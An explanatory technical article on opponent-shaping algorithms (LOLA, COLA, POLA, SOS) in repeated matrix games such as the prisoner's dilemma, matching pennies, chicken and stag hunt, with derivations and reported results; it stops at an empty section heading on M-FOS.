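# How opponent-shaping algorithms behave in matching pennies, the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and stag hunt

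## The four games, the learners and what counts as a gain

Opponent shaping is a technique in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. An ordinary learner changes its behaviour to increase its own reward and treats everyone else's behaviour as fixed. An opponent-shaping algorithm also takes into account that the others are learning, and chooses its own changes to steer theirs. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known one, LOLA. COLA, POLA, M-FOS and Advantage Alignment came later. "Opponent" means the other player, even in games where the two players want nearly the same thing.

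Researchers usually test opponent-shaping algorithms first on matching pennies, the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and the stag hunt. Each game has two players with two actions each, so a computer can often calculate the players' expected payoffs exactly. The games differ in how much the players' interests conflict, so the same algorithm can raise both players' payoffs in one game and lower them in another.

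### Four payoff matrices

The payoffs below for the first three games come from *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Each cell lists the row player's payoff first. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can raise their payoff by changing only their own strategy.

In the prisoner's dilemma each player cooperates or defects.

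| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player gets a higher payoff by defecting whether the other player cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0), so mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a single round. It also has the smallest total payoff, 2, while mutual cooperation has the largest, 6.

In matching pennies one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ.

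| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In matching pennies, a player loses to an opponent who can predict its choices, and the only equilibrium has both players choosing heads with probability one half. Their payoffs add up to 0 in every cell, so no outcome has a higher total than another.

Chicken puts two drivers on a collision course. Each can swerve or go straight.

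| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Straight | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Chicken has two pure-strategy equilibria, in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight. In a third equilibrium, each driver swerves half the time and gets an average of 2. The total payoff is highest, at 6, when both swerve, but this is not an equilibrium because either driver could get 4 by going straight instead. The total is lowest, at 0, when both go straight and crash.

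In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, or either can catch a hare alone. The matrix here comes from *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025). Each hunter gets 4 if they catch a stag together. If one hunts hare while the other waits for the stag, the first gets 3 and the second gets 0. The matrix used by Lee and colleagues has the same payoffs for these outcomes.

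| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hare | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the stag hunt, it is an equilibrium for both players to hunt stag, which gives the largest total payoff, 8, and another for both to hunt hare, which gives the smallest, 2. There is again a mixed equilibrium, in which each player hunts stag half the time and earns 2 on average. A player can earn more than its partner only by hunting hare while the partner hunts stag, and it then gets 3 instead of the 4 it would have got by hunting stag too. The stag hunt is the only one of the four games in which exploiting the other player lowers the exploiter's own payoff.

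### Repetition and memory-one policies

A single round leaves no room for reward or retaliation, so the experiments repeat the game many times. In the infinitely repeated version a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rounds count for less. If a player receives $r_t$ in round $t$, its value is

$$V=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r_t\right].$$

The factor $(1-\gamma)$ turns the sum into a per-round average, so a player who gets 3 every round has a value of 3. Foerster and colleagues used $\gamma=0.96$ for the prisoner's dilemma, because cooperation needs a long horizon, and 0.9 for matching pennies, where learning was steadier with the lower figure.

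Repeating a game creates new equilibria. A famous one in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual tit-for-tat, in which each player cooperates first and then copies the other's last action. Against tit-for-tat, defecting once and then returning to cooperation gains 2 immediately (5 instead of 3) but loses 3 in the next round (0 instead of 3), so it lowers the discounted return whenever $\gamma$ is above two thirds. Permanent defection is even worse at $\gamma=0.96$, with a value of 1.16 compared with 3 for steady cooperation. Mutual permanent defection is still an equilibrium too, and the payoffs don't determine which of the two a pair of learners will reach.

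Most of the exact experiments restrict players to memory-one policies, which depend only on the last round. McAvoy and Nowak (2019), in *Reactive learning strategies for iterated games*, write such a policy as five probabilities of cooperating, $(p_0, p_{CC}, p_{CD}, p_{DC}, p_{DD})$. The first applies to the opening round, and each of the others applies after one of the four outcomes of the previous round. The subscripts list the player's own action first. Tit-for-tat is $(1,1,0,1,0)$, and always defecting is five zeros. In the other games, heads, swerving or hunting stag takes the place of cooperation.

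Against a memory-one player, an opponent with a longer memory can reach only payoffs that it could also reach with a memory-one policy, a result that McAvoy and Nowak take from William Press and Freeman Dyson. Restricting both players to memory-one policies still limits what learners can discover, since two players with longer memories might settle into patterns that no memory-one pair can produce.

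Memory-one policies are convenient because two of them, $p$ and $q$, make the repeated game a Markov chain, which moves among four states (CC, CD, DC and DD) with probabilities that depend only on the current state. The row vector $\mu_0$ lists the probabilities of the four states in the opening round, found by multiplying the two players' opening probabilities. For example, the probability that both cooperate is $p_0 q_0$.

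A four-by-four matrix $M$ holds the chances of moving from one state to the next. The chance of going from CD to CC, for instance, is $p_{CD}\,q_{DC}$, because what one player remembers as "I cooperated, the other defected" the other player remembers the opposite way round. After $t$ rounds the distribution is $\mu_0M^t$. Summing over all rounds with their discounts gives

$$V=(1-\gamma)\,\mu_0\,(I-\gamma M)^{-1}\,r,$$

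where $I$ is the identity matrix and $r$ lists the player's payoffs in the four states, here $(3,0,5,1)$. For tit-for-tat against constant defection at $\gamma=0.96$, the formula gives 0.96 to tit-for-tat and 1.16 to the defector: one lost round, then mutual defection for ever.

A learner can differentiate this expression directly to compute exactly which small change in its five probabilities would raise its value. This is usually not possible in games of finite length. In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023), the prisoner's dilemma has a fixed number of rounds, and the learners have to estimate their expected payoffs from sampled play.

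### Naive learners

A naive learner improves its own payoff by gradient steps while treating the other player's policy as fixed. Let $\phi_k$ be its parameters after $k$ updates, typically one number per state that a logistic function converts into a probability. With step size $\alpha$, the update is

$$\phi_{k+1}=\phi_k+\alpha\,\nabla_{\phi}V(\phi_k,\theta_k),$$

where $\theta_k$ stands for the other player's current parameters and $V$ is the naive learner's own value. When the other player really does stand still, a small enough step helps. When both players move at once, each has computed the right step for a situation that no longer exists.

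Where does a pair of them end up? For a player who only picks a probability for a single round, Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2013), in *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*, worked out the answer for every game with two players and two actions. With very small steps, the players' average payoffs always approach those of some Nash equilibrium, even if their strategies never settle. Let $a$ and $b$ be the row and column players' probabilities of taking the first action in the matrices above. Putting the payoffs into the formula of Singh and colleagues gives these dynamics:

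| Game | Row player's gradient | Where the pair ends |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | $-1-b$ | Both defect, from any start |
| Matching pennies | $4b-2$ | Endless cycling around one half |
| Chicken | $1-2b$ | One swerves, the other goes straight |
| Stag hunt | $2b-1$ | Both hunt stag or both hunt hare |

The column player has the same gradient with $a$ in place of $b$, except in matching pennies, where it is $2-4a$. In chicken the driver who starts out more inclined to swerve ends up swerving for good. In the stag hunt the pair reaches the stag if the two starting probabilities add up to more than 1, and otherwise falls back on hare. (An exact tie in either game leads to the mixed equilibrium, but the smallest disturbance breaks it.)

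Repeated play with memory allows strategies that this analysis leaves out, such as tit-for-tat, but naive learners mostly fail to find them. Consider two players in the prisoner's dilemma who start by choosing at random in every state. Neither player's action affects what the other does later, so only the immediate payoff matters, and defection earns 3 on average against 1.5 for cooperation. Both drift towards defection and then seldom visit the state of mutual cooperation, so learning does little to change what they do there. Cooijmans, Aghajohari and Courville (2023), in *Meta-Value Learning*, note that naive learning finds tit-for-tat only if it starts close enough to it. Foerster and colleagues found that naive pairs averaged −1.98 when the payoffs were −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection.

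Garcia Segura and colleagues trained pairs of naive learners built on a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, in all four games. Every pair in the prisoner's dilemma reached mutual defection. In chicken, each run settled on one of the two pure-strategy equilibria, and in the stag hunt, nine of the ten runs ended with both players hunting hare. Ten runs of one model are weak evidence for that share, and the gradient analysis suggests that other starting points would change it.

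Matching pennies is the least settled case. The language-model pairs chose between their two moves at close to even odds, with average payoffs near zero, but only after the experimenters cut the learning rate tenfold and reduced another training setting. At the original settings, the players drifted into deterministic play. The naive learners of Foerster and colleagues also drifted into deterministic play. Their average payoff was 0, with a standard deviation of 0.37 across runs, so in a typical run one player was well ahead when training stopped.

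### Steering another learner

Opponent shaping means choosing one's own updates to influence how another learner updates, and the player that does this is called the shaper. LOLA, for example, adds to the ordinary gradient a term for the effect of its own policy on the other player's next step. Fixed policies can have a similar influence, since tit-for-tat never changes but makes cooperation worth learning. Lee and colleagues ran an experiment to tell the two apart, using DUOS, an update rule they had trained instead of deriving by hand. After 50 matches of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a naive learner facing DUOS cooperated in 92.9% of rounds, while DUOS itself cooperated in 16.4%. When they reran the matches with DUOS's final policy fixed from the first match, the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. The cooperation therefore came from how DUOS's policy changed over time.

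### Baselines, mutual gains and one-sided gains

The baseline for judging a shaper's effect is what two naive learners earn against each other in the same game and set-up. A gain is mutual if both players earn more than the baseline, and one-sided if the shaper earns more and the other player earns less.

Neither definition depends on which player scores higher. In the prisoner's dilemma above, where the baseline is about 1 each, suppose (with invented numbers) that a shaper averages 2.9 and the other player averages 1.6. The shaper has beaten its opponent, but the gain is mutual because the opponent still does better than it would have against another naive learner. If the scores are instead 4.2 and 0.6, the gain is one-sided because the opponent falls below the baseline, even though the total has risen from 4.5 to 4.8. So neither the total nor the gap between the scores is enough to show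 whether both players benefited or one was harmed.

Real results can look like the first case. When Foerster and colleagues set LOLA against a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma, LOLA averaged −1.28 per round and the naive learner −1.54. Two naive learners averaged −1.99 each. The naive learner therefore scored lower than LOLA, but almost half a point per round higher than naive learners did against each other.

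The payoff matrices limit which gains are possible. In matching pennies, the players cannot both gain. In the prisoner's dilemma, the baseline total of 2 is the smallest possible, so almost any change in behaviour raises the total, whoever gets the increase. Chicken leaves much less room to raise the total, because a naive pair that has settled already earns 5 out of a possible 6. If a shaper always forces the other driver to swerve, the shaper gets 4 and the other driver gets 1, so the total is still 5.

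Chicken also makes the baseline hard to set. Naive learners get 2.5 each when averaged over many random starts, but in a settled run one gets 4 and the other gets 1, so anything that shifts the starting point can look like skill. Garcia Segura and colleagues met this problem when they gave one of two naive learners a running count of the moves played so far. That player averaged 2.60 to its opponent's 1.38 (their chicken pays 3 and 1 at the equilibria), but the two players had started out inclined towards the outcome that favoured the informed one. When the experimenters relabelled the opponent's actions, which shifted its opening behaviour, the informed player got 1.00 and the opponent 3.00 in every run. A claimed gain in chicken therefore needs a baseline averaged over many starts, or a shaper that also wins from unfavourable ones.

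### Why self-play is a separate test

Experimenters pair a shaper with a naive learner to see whether the shaper can steer a simpler opponent. They also pair the shaper with a copy of itself, which is called self-play. Good results in one pairing are weak evidence of good results in the other.

Part of the reason is that many shapers rely on a model of their opponent. LOLA assumes that the other player takes naive gradient steps, which is true of a naive learner but not of another LOLA learner. Cooijmans and colleagues call such methods inconsistent for this reason. The other part is strategic and would remain even if every model were accurate. Threatening until the other side yields works against players who yield, but when both players do it, neither yields.

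A high score against a naive learner doesn't show that an algorithm plays well against other opponents. The clearest numbers come from the chicken experiments in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022), where each driver scores −100 in a crash and a driver who goes straight while the other swerves scores 1. LOLA averaged 0.94 against a naive learner, close to the maximum of 1, but −85.96 against itself.

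An algorithm can score well against a copy of itself without ever outscoring an opponent. Two tit-for-tat players in the prisoner's dilemma earn 3 each, the best equal outcome, but tit-for-tat never finishes ahead of the player it faces. Lee and colleagues therefore leave self-play out of their tournament scores and rank it in a separate table. That table omits matching pennies because two copies of one algorithm must average zero there, however they play. Researchers can still use self-play in that game to check whether the players settle down. Foerster and colleagues found a standard deviation between runs of 0.02 for LOLA pairs, compared with 0.37 for naive pairs.

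## Methods that look ahead through the opponent's next update: LOLA, COLA and POLA

LOLA, COLA and POLA learners all try to improve the payoff they expect after the opponent's next update, rather than their payoff against the opponent's current policy. COLA fixes LOLA's incorrect model of opponents that are also shapers. POLA addresses a different problem, which is that LOLA can learn different behaviour depending on which parameters are used to represent a policy.

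### From the objective to LOLA's update

Call the shaper player 1, with parameters $\theta_1$ and value $V_1$, and the other learner player 2, with $\theta_2$ and $V_2$. The symbols $\nabla_1$ and $\nabla_2$ stand for gradients with respect to $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. A naive player 1 climbs $V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2)$. Foerster and colleagues replaced this with

$$V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2+\Delta\theta_2),$$

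where $\Delta\theta_2$ is the change that player 2 is about to make. Player 1 has to predict that change, and LOLA predicts a single naive step:

$$\Delta\theta_2=\eta\,\nabla_2V_2(\theta_1,\theta_2).$$

The look-ahead rate $\eta$ is the step size that the shaper assumes the other learner will take, which may differ from the real one. Most importantly, the formula contains $\theta_1$. Which policy changes benefit player 2 depends on how player 1 behaves, so player 1 can alter player 2's next step by changing its own policy.

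For a small step, a first-order Taylor expansion (a straight-line approximation) puts player 1's payoff after player 2's update at about

$$V_1+(\nabla_2V_1)^{\top}\Delta\theta_2,$$

with $V_1$ and its gradient both taken at the current parameters.

Both factors in the last product depend on $\theta_1$, so differentiating with respect to $\theta_1$ adds two terms to the naive gradient:

$$\nabla_1V_1+\eta\,(\nabla_2V_1)^{\top}\nabla_1\nabla_2V_2+\eta\,(\nabla_2V_2)^{\top}\nabla_1\nabla_2V_1.$$

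The term with $\nabla_1\nabla_2V_2$ is the shaping term. It multiplies the effect of player 2's policy on player 1's payoff by the effect of player 1's policy on the direction in which player 2 learns. If player 1 would gain from player 2 cooperating more, the shaping term moves player 1 towards behaviour that makes cooperation more rewarding for player 2.

The term with $\nabla_1\nabla_2V_1$ does no steering. It adjusts player 1 to the place where it expects player 2 to be, and it would still be there if player 1 had no influence on player 2 at all. Foerster and colleagues dropped it, because they wanted the rule to concentrate on steering, and left its effect for later work. With $\delta$ as player 1's own step size, the original LOLA update is therefore

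$$\theta_1\leftarrow\theta_1+\delta\left[\nabla_1V_1+\eta\,(\nabla_2V_1)^{\top}\nabla_1\nabla_2V_2\right].$$

For games without an exact formula for the value, Foerster and colleagues estimated these derivatives from sampled episodes. The estimate of the second derivative is correct on average, but it multiplies random quantities from both players and so tends to be noisy.

Lee and colleagues note that LOLA, COLA and POLA all require knowing the opponent's parameters, payoffs and learning rule. If the parameters are hidden, a LOLA learner can instead fit a model of the opponent's policy to the actions it has seen, but it still has to know the opponent's payoffs and assume how the opponent learns.

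### Taylor LOLA and exact LOLA

Later papers use the name LOLA for slightly different rules. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) restores the dropped term. Another version skips the expansion and differentiates $V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2+\Delta\theta_2)$ directly, with $\Delta\theta_2$ as a function of $\theta_1$. In *COLA*, Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) call this exact LOLA and the expanded version Taylor LOLA. (LOLA-Ex in the original paper is instead the Taylor rule with derivatives computed from a formula rather than from samples.) Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) also differentiate directly in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, and say that in their experience this generally gives better and more consistent results.

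Willi and colleagues found only one game in which the choice between Taylor LOLA and exact LOLA changed what the players learned. It was a version of chicken in which both drivers get 0 if they both swerve, a lone swerver gets −1 while the other driver gets 1, and each driver gets −100 in a crash. At a high look-ahead rate, players using Taylor LOLA crashed, while those using exact LOLA swerved.

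A calculation with these payoffs suggests why. Suppose that both drivers swerve half the time, that the parameters are log-odds (the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$ for a probability $p$) and that the look-ahead rate is 0.5. The predicted naive step then raises the other driver's probability of swerving from 50% to 99.8%. The shaper would earn about 0.4 after that step, but the straight-line approximation puts its payoff at 53, although the maximum in this game is 1. Taylor LOLA therefore keeps pressing an opponent that it already predicts will swerve.

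### What the shaping term does in each game

A single round is enough to show how the shaping term differs between games. The calculation below is an illustration, not an experimental result. Let $a$ and $b$ be the probabilities that the row and column players take the first action in the matrix. We use these probabilities directly as the parameters and start both at one half.

In the stag hunt with payoffs 4, 0, 3 and 1, the two values are

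$$V_1=2ab+2b-a+1,\qquad V_2=2ab+2a-b+1.$$

The row hunter's naive gradient is $2b-1$, which is zero at $b=1/2$. The row hunter's payoff rises with $b$ at the rate $\partial V_1/\partial b=2a+2$, which is 3 at $a=1/2$. The partner's gradient is $2a-1$, which rises by 2 for each unit of $a$. The shaping term is $\eta$ times these two rates, $\eta\times3\times2=6\eta$, and it pushes the row hunter towards hunting stag.

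The same steps give the other rows of the table. The payoffs are the row player's, read along the top row of the matrix and then the bottom row. A positive number means a push towards the first action.

| Game | Naive gradient | $\partial V_1/\partial b$ | $\partial^2V_2/\partial a\,\partial b$ | Shaping term | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies (1, −1, −1, 1) | 0 | 0 | −4 | 0 | None at one half |
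| Chicken (3, 1, 4, 0) | 0 | 3 | −2 | $-6\eta$ | Straight |
| Stag hunt (4, 0, 3, 1) | 0 | 3 | 2 | $6\eta$ | Stag |
| Stag hunt (4, 0, 3, 3) | −1 | 2 | 4 | $8\eta$ | Stag |
| Prisoner's dilemma (−1, −3, 0, −2) | −1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Prisoner's dilemma (3, 0, 5, 1) | −1.5 | 3.5 | −1 | $-3.5\eta$ | Defect |

In matching pennies the term equals $-8\eta(2a-1)$. It is zero when the row player chooses heads half the time, whatever the column player does, and otherwise it pushes the row player's probability of heads back towards one half. A player who favours heads can expect the opponent to learn to exploit this, and LOLA's update accounts for that loss in advance. Naive learners move in circles, but when both players use LOLA with small steps, they spiral inward.

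In chicken the row driver gains when the column driver swerves, and the more often the row driver goes straight, the more the column driver gains by swerving. LOLA therefore pushes the row driver towards Straight, which works well against a driver who adapts without looking ahead. The column driver gets the same push if it also uses LOLA. The row driver's full gradient is $1-2b-8\eta+4\eta a$, which is negative for any pair of policies when $\eta$ is above one quarter. Two LOLA learners with a look-ahead rate this high end up crashing from any starting point.

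The push in the first stag hunt is just as large but has the opposite sign, because hunting stag makes the partner more inclined to hunt stag, which is what the row hunter wants. In the other version of the game, a hare is worth 3 whatever the partner does. The naive gradient there is −1, towards the hare, so LOLA turns towards the stag only if the push, $8\eta$, is greater than 1, which requires a look-ahead rate $\eta$ above one eighth. Restoring the dropped term subtracts $4\eta$ from the push and raises the threshold to one quarter.

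Experiments show a similar dependence on the look-ahead rate. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, every algorithm that Willi and colleagues compared ended in mutual defection at a rate of 0.03. Rates from different papers are hard to compare because their effect depends on the scale of the payoffs. The shaping term is a product of two payoff effects, so doubling all the payoffs has the same effect on LOLA's direction as doubling $\eta$. The definition of the value also matters. At a discount factor of 0.96, a rate of 1 applied to the discounted sum of payoffs is equivalent to a rate of 25 applied to the per-round average.

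LOLA cannot learn to cooperate in the single-round prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs −1, −3, 0 and −2, defecting gains a player 1 whatever the other does, so player 1 cannot change what player 2 learns. With 3, 0, 5 and 1, defecting gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector, so a LOLA player can make defection less tempting for the other only by defecting more itself.

Memory changes this. With the payoffs −1, −3, 0 and −2 again, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by one point and raises the other player's by two. Suppose player 1 cooperates with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ after player 2 has cooperated and $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$ after it has defected. Player 2 cooperates with probability $q$ in every round, starting from one half. Cooperating once more lowers player 2's payoff by one point now and raises it by $2\times2\varepsilon$ on average in the next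 round, so its gradient with respect to $q$ is $-1+4\gamma\varepsilon$.

When $q$ is one half, $\varepsilon$ has no effect on player 1's payoff, so a naive learner would not change it. At $\varepsilon=0$, LOLA's shaping term for $\varepsilon$ is $\eta\times2\times4\gamma$, or about $7.7\eta$ at $\gamma=0.96$. This term pushes player 1 to reward cooperation and punish defection, as tit-for-tat does. Once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 0.26, player 2's own gradient points towards cooperation.

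### When the opponent looks ahead too: COLA

A LOLA learner predicts that its opponent will take a naive step, so in self-play both players predict wrongly. Foerster and colleagues also tested second-order LOLA, which predicts a LOLA step instead, and found that it gained nothing over ordinary LOLA in the prisoner's dilemma. Two second-order learners still predict each other wrongly, because each expects the other to take an ordinary LOLA step.

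Willi and colleagues studied the whole ladder. Let $h_1^0$ and $h_2^0$ be the two naive steps, and define each further level by

$$h_1^{n+1}=\alpha\nabla_1\big[V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2+h_2^n)\big],\qquad h_2^{n+1}=\alpha\nabla_2\big[V_2(\theta_1+h_1^n,\theta_2)\big].$$

Here $\alpha$ is both the learning rate and the look-ahead rate, and the gradients account for how each $h^n$ depends on both players' parameters. Level 1 is exact LOLA. If the levels and their gradients converge, each player's prediction in the limit matches what the other player does.

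The higher orders of LOLA may not converge to a limit. Below a certain look-ahead rate, each level makes the two predictions more accurate, and above it the errors grow. With log-odds as parameters, this threshold lay between 0.01 and 0.05 in the chicken game with the large crash penalty, and between 1 and 5 in matching pennies. Each extra level also requires another order of derivatives. Schäfer and Anandkumar had claimed that competitive gradient descent reproduces the higher orders of LOLA, which would have given the limit in a single formula. Willi and colleagues proved that it doesn't, because its expansion gives the higher orders of a method without the shaping term.

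COLA, short for Consistent LOLA, avoids the ladder by looking directly for a pair of update functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ that predict each other correctly:

$$f_1(\theta_1,\theta_2)=\alpha\nabla_1\big[V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2+f_2(\theta_1,\theta_2))\big],$$

$$f_2(\theta_1,\theta_2)=\alpha\nabla_2\big[V_2(\theta_1+f_1(\theta_1,\theta_2),\theta_2)\big].$$

Each player's update is then the best small step given the update the other player will actually make. Two small neural networks represent $f_1$ and $f_2$, taking both players' parameters as input and outputting the updates. To train them, Willi and colleagues drew random pairs of policies, with log-odds between −7 and 7 in the matrix games, measured the gap between the two sides of each equation, and adjusted the networks to shrink it. They call this gap the consistency loss. The procedure needs only second derivatives. After training, the networks'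 outputs replace the gradient steps when the two players learn the game.

Consistency can make learning converge where LOLA diverges, as in a simple game with values $-xy$ and $xy$. The game resembles matching pennies, but $x$ and $y$ are not restricted to the range of probabilities, and the equilibrium is $x=y=0$. At $\alpha=1$, each Taylor LOLA step (with the dropped term restored) doubles the squared distance from the equilibrium, while each step of the linear solution to the consistency equations multiplies it by 2/9. Willi and colleagues proved that this solution converges at every look-ahead rate, and faster at higher ones. In matching pennies itself, at a look-ahead rate of 10, COLA converged but LOLA mostly did not.

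COLA's behaviour in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is poor evidence about what truly consistent learners would do, because COLA was not fully consistent in this game. At a look-ahead rate of 1, its consistency loss was 1.06, far below the 381 of fourth-order LOLA but well above zero. At a rate of 0.03, its loss was 0.16, compared with 0.002 for ordinary LOLA, so it was less consistent than the method it was meant to correct.

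The equations can also have more than one solution, so in theory two players who train their networks separately could learn different ones and still mispredict each other. But separate training runs gave very similar updates in the games that Willi and colleagues checked.

### The Tandem game

LOLA has another defect, which many people attributed to its inconsistency. It can push players away from an outcome that neither has any reason to leave. Letcher and colleagues designed the Tandem game to show this. Two riders sit on a tandem facing opposite directions and pedal with forces $x$ and $y$. Each wants the forces to cancel but would also like to pedal forwards. Their losses, which they want to make small, are

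$$L_1=(x+y)^2-2x,\qquad L_2=(x+y)^2-2y.$$

Both gradients are zero wherever $x+y=1$. All these points are stable fixed points, the closest thing in a game to a local minimum of a single function. The riders' average loss is $s(s-1)$, where $s=x+y$, so it is zero at these points.

Now let both riders use LOLA. The first would benefit if $y$ fell, and pedalling harder gives the second rider a reason to ease off, so LOLA increases $x$. The second rider increases $y$ for the same reason. Neither eases off. They settle where

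$$x+y=\frac{1-2\alpha}{1-4\alpha},$$

which is 4/3 at $\alpha=0.1$, with an average loss of 4/9. From $\alpha=1/4$ upwards they never settle at all. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour arrogant, since each rider expects to steer the other without being steered.

Willi and colleagues showed that consistent learners also leave $x+y=1$, so the false model of the opponent is not the cause. At $\alpha=1$, one solution of the consistency equations has both riders change their force by $-\tfrac12(x+y-2)$. At a stable fixed point this is $+\tfrac12$ each, so both pedal harder. They reach $x+y=2$ after one step and stay there, with an average loss of 2. Another solution changes both forces by $-2(x+y+1)$, which is $-4$ each at the same points, and the riders then move further and further away.

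Consistency does reduce the damage. Willi and colleagues give the linear solutions for every $\alpha$, and of the two, only one ever settles. Working out its resting point gives

$$x+y=\frac{1+\sqrt{1+8\alpha}}{2},$$

where the average loss is exactly $2\alpha$. At $\alpha=0.1$ that is 0.2, less than half of LOLA's 4/9 but still worse than the zero that naive learners reach.

The remaining loss arises because COLA, like LOLA, differentiates through the opponent's step as if the opponent could respond to a change in $\theta_1$ within the same update. Letcher and colleagues point out that this is inaccurate, because an opponent cannot see the new parameters until the next step. Two consistent learners predict each other's updates correctly but still overestimate how much they can influence those updates.

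Letcher and colleagues' own remedy, Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), scales down the shaping term. Without that term, but with the one that Foerster and colleagues dropped, the rule becomes LookAhead, which Zhang and Lesser published in 2010. LookAhead leaves fixed points in place, but it mostly defects in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. SOS multiplies the shaping term by a number $p$ between 0 (LookAhead) and 1 (LOLA), and recalculates $p$ at every step. It lowers $p$ if the combined update would otherwise point against LookAhead's, and also when the players' gradients are nearly zero, a sign that a fixed point is close. SOS provably converges to stable fixed points if it starts near them and the learning rate is small enough. In the $xy$ game above, it diverges for any $\alpha$ greater than 1. SOS reached an average loss of zero in the Tandem game and learned tit-for-tat about as often as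 LOLA.

### The same policy in different numbers: POLA

The stag hunt calculation used probabilities as parameters, but most experiments use log-odds, which describe the same policies. In the version where hunting hare always gives 3, LOLA needed a look-ahead rate above 1/8 to turn towards the stag. With log-odds, the rate must exceed 2. At a rate of 1, two LOLA learners with the same behaviour and payoffs would therefore move in opposite directions only because one stores a probability and the other its log-odds.

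A larger $\eta$ doesn't solve the problem in general, because the increase needed depends on the opponent's policy. Log-odds parameters scale the shaping term by $[b(1-b)]^2$ relative to the naive gradient. This factor is 1/16 when the opponent plays at even odds and about 1/120 when it takes one action 90% of the time.

Zhao and colleagues found the same sensitivity in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They built two neural networks with different weights but the same policy, and a single LOLA update gave them very different policies. In another test, they mixed the five log-odds of a memory-one policy with an invertible matrix. The new parameters could still represent every memory-one policy, but changing one of them now changed several probabilities. LOLA learned tit-for-tat with the original parameters but not with the mixed ones.

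Their remedy, POLA (proximal LOLA), begins with another way of writing an ordinary gradient step. The step $\theta+\lambda\nabla V(\theta)$ is the choice of $\theta'$ that maximises

$$V(\theta)+\nabla V(\theta)^{\top}(\theta'-\theta)-\frac{1}{2\lambda}\lVert\theta'-\theta\rVert^2.$$

A gradient step balances a linear estimate of the gain against a penalty for the distance moved in parameter space, so the step depends on how the policy is parameterized. Moving a probability from 0.50 to 0.60 changes it by 0.10, and moving it from 0.90 to 0.99 changes it by 0.09. In log-odds, the first change is 0.4 and the second is 2.4. The first move therefore has the larger penalty if the parameters are probabilities, and the second does if they are log-odds.

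POLA penalises changes in the policy itself. Player 1 chooses

$$\theta_1'=\arg\max_{\theta_1''}\Big[V_1\big(\theta_1'',\theta_2'(\theta_1'')\big)-\beta_{\text{out}}\,D(\pi_{\theta_1}\Vert\pi_{\theta_1''})\Big],$$

and assumes that player 2 will respond with

$$\theta_2'(\theta_1'')=\arg\max_{\theta_2''}\Big[V_2(\theta_1'',\theta_2'')-\beta_{\text{in}}\,D(\pi_{\theta_2}\Vert\pi_{\theta_2''})\Big].$$

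Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy that the parameters $\theta$ produce, and $D$ measures how far apart two policies are. The weights $\beta_{\text{out}}$ and $\beta_{\text{in}}$ control the step sizes, with a heavier penalty giving a smaller change. Everything inside the brackets depends only on the policies, so if each maximum is unique, players who start with the same behaviour end with the same behaviour, whatever parameters produce it. Zhao and colleagues also show that LOLA is a special case of POLA, with linear approximations of both players' objectives and squared distances between parameters in place of $D$.

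Solving both problems exactly is usually infeasible, so POLA has two approximate versions. Outer POLA keeps LOLA's naive gradient step for player 2 and applies the policy penalty only to player 1. It repeats small gradient steps on player 1's objective until the result stops changing. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, averaged equally over the states of the game. Outer POLA suits games whose values can be computed exactly. Because player 2's predicted step is still an ordinary gradient in player 2's parameters, the method still depends somewhat on how player 2's policy is parameterized. Even so, outer POLA behaved almost the same with the two equivalent networks and learned tit-for-tat in most of the cases with mixed parameters.

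POLA-DiCE is the version for games in which the learner must estimate values from sampled play. It uses DiCE, a method of estimating higher derivatives from samples. POLA-DiCE applies both penalties, averages them over the states that the players visited, and takes a fixed number of gradient steps on each objective. With a single outer step and no penalties, it becomes LOLA-DiCE, the sampled form of exact LOLA. The extra steps take a lot of computation because each requires fresh episodes in a simulator, and Zhao and colleagues assume that the learner knows the rules of the environment well enough to run one.

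POLA has a further advantage when the opponent's parameters are hidden. A learner can infer the opponent's policy from its actions, but not the parameters that produce it. A LOLA learner therefore has to choose parameters for its model of the opponent, and this arbitrary choice affects what it learns. An ideal POLA learner makes the same update whichever parameters it uses to represent that policy.

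Lee and colleagues provide some outside confirmation that these rules behave as their inventors reported. They reproduced LOLA's published self-play score in the prisoner's dilemma almost exactly, and their version of outer POLA agreed with the original code to within a billionth.

Like LOLA, POLA is inconsistent in self-play, because each player wrongly expects a naive opponent, though one that takes a penalised step. COLA corrects this inconsistency, but its updates still depend on how a policy is parameterised, because its equations contain gradients with respect to the parameters. Zhao and colleagues left combining the two corrections to future work.

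## Methods that shape without differentiating through the opponent: M-FOS and Advantage Alignment

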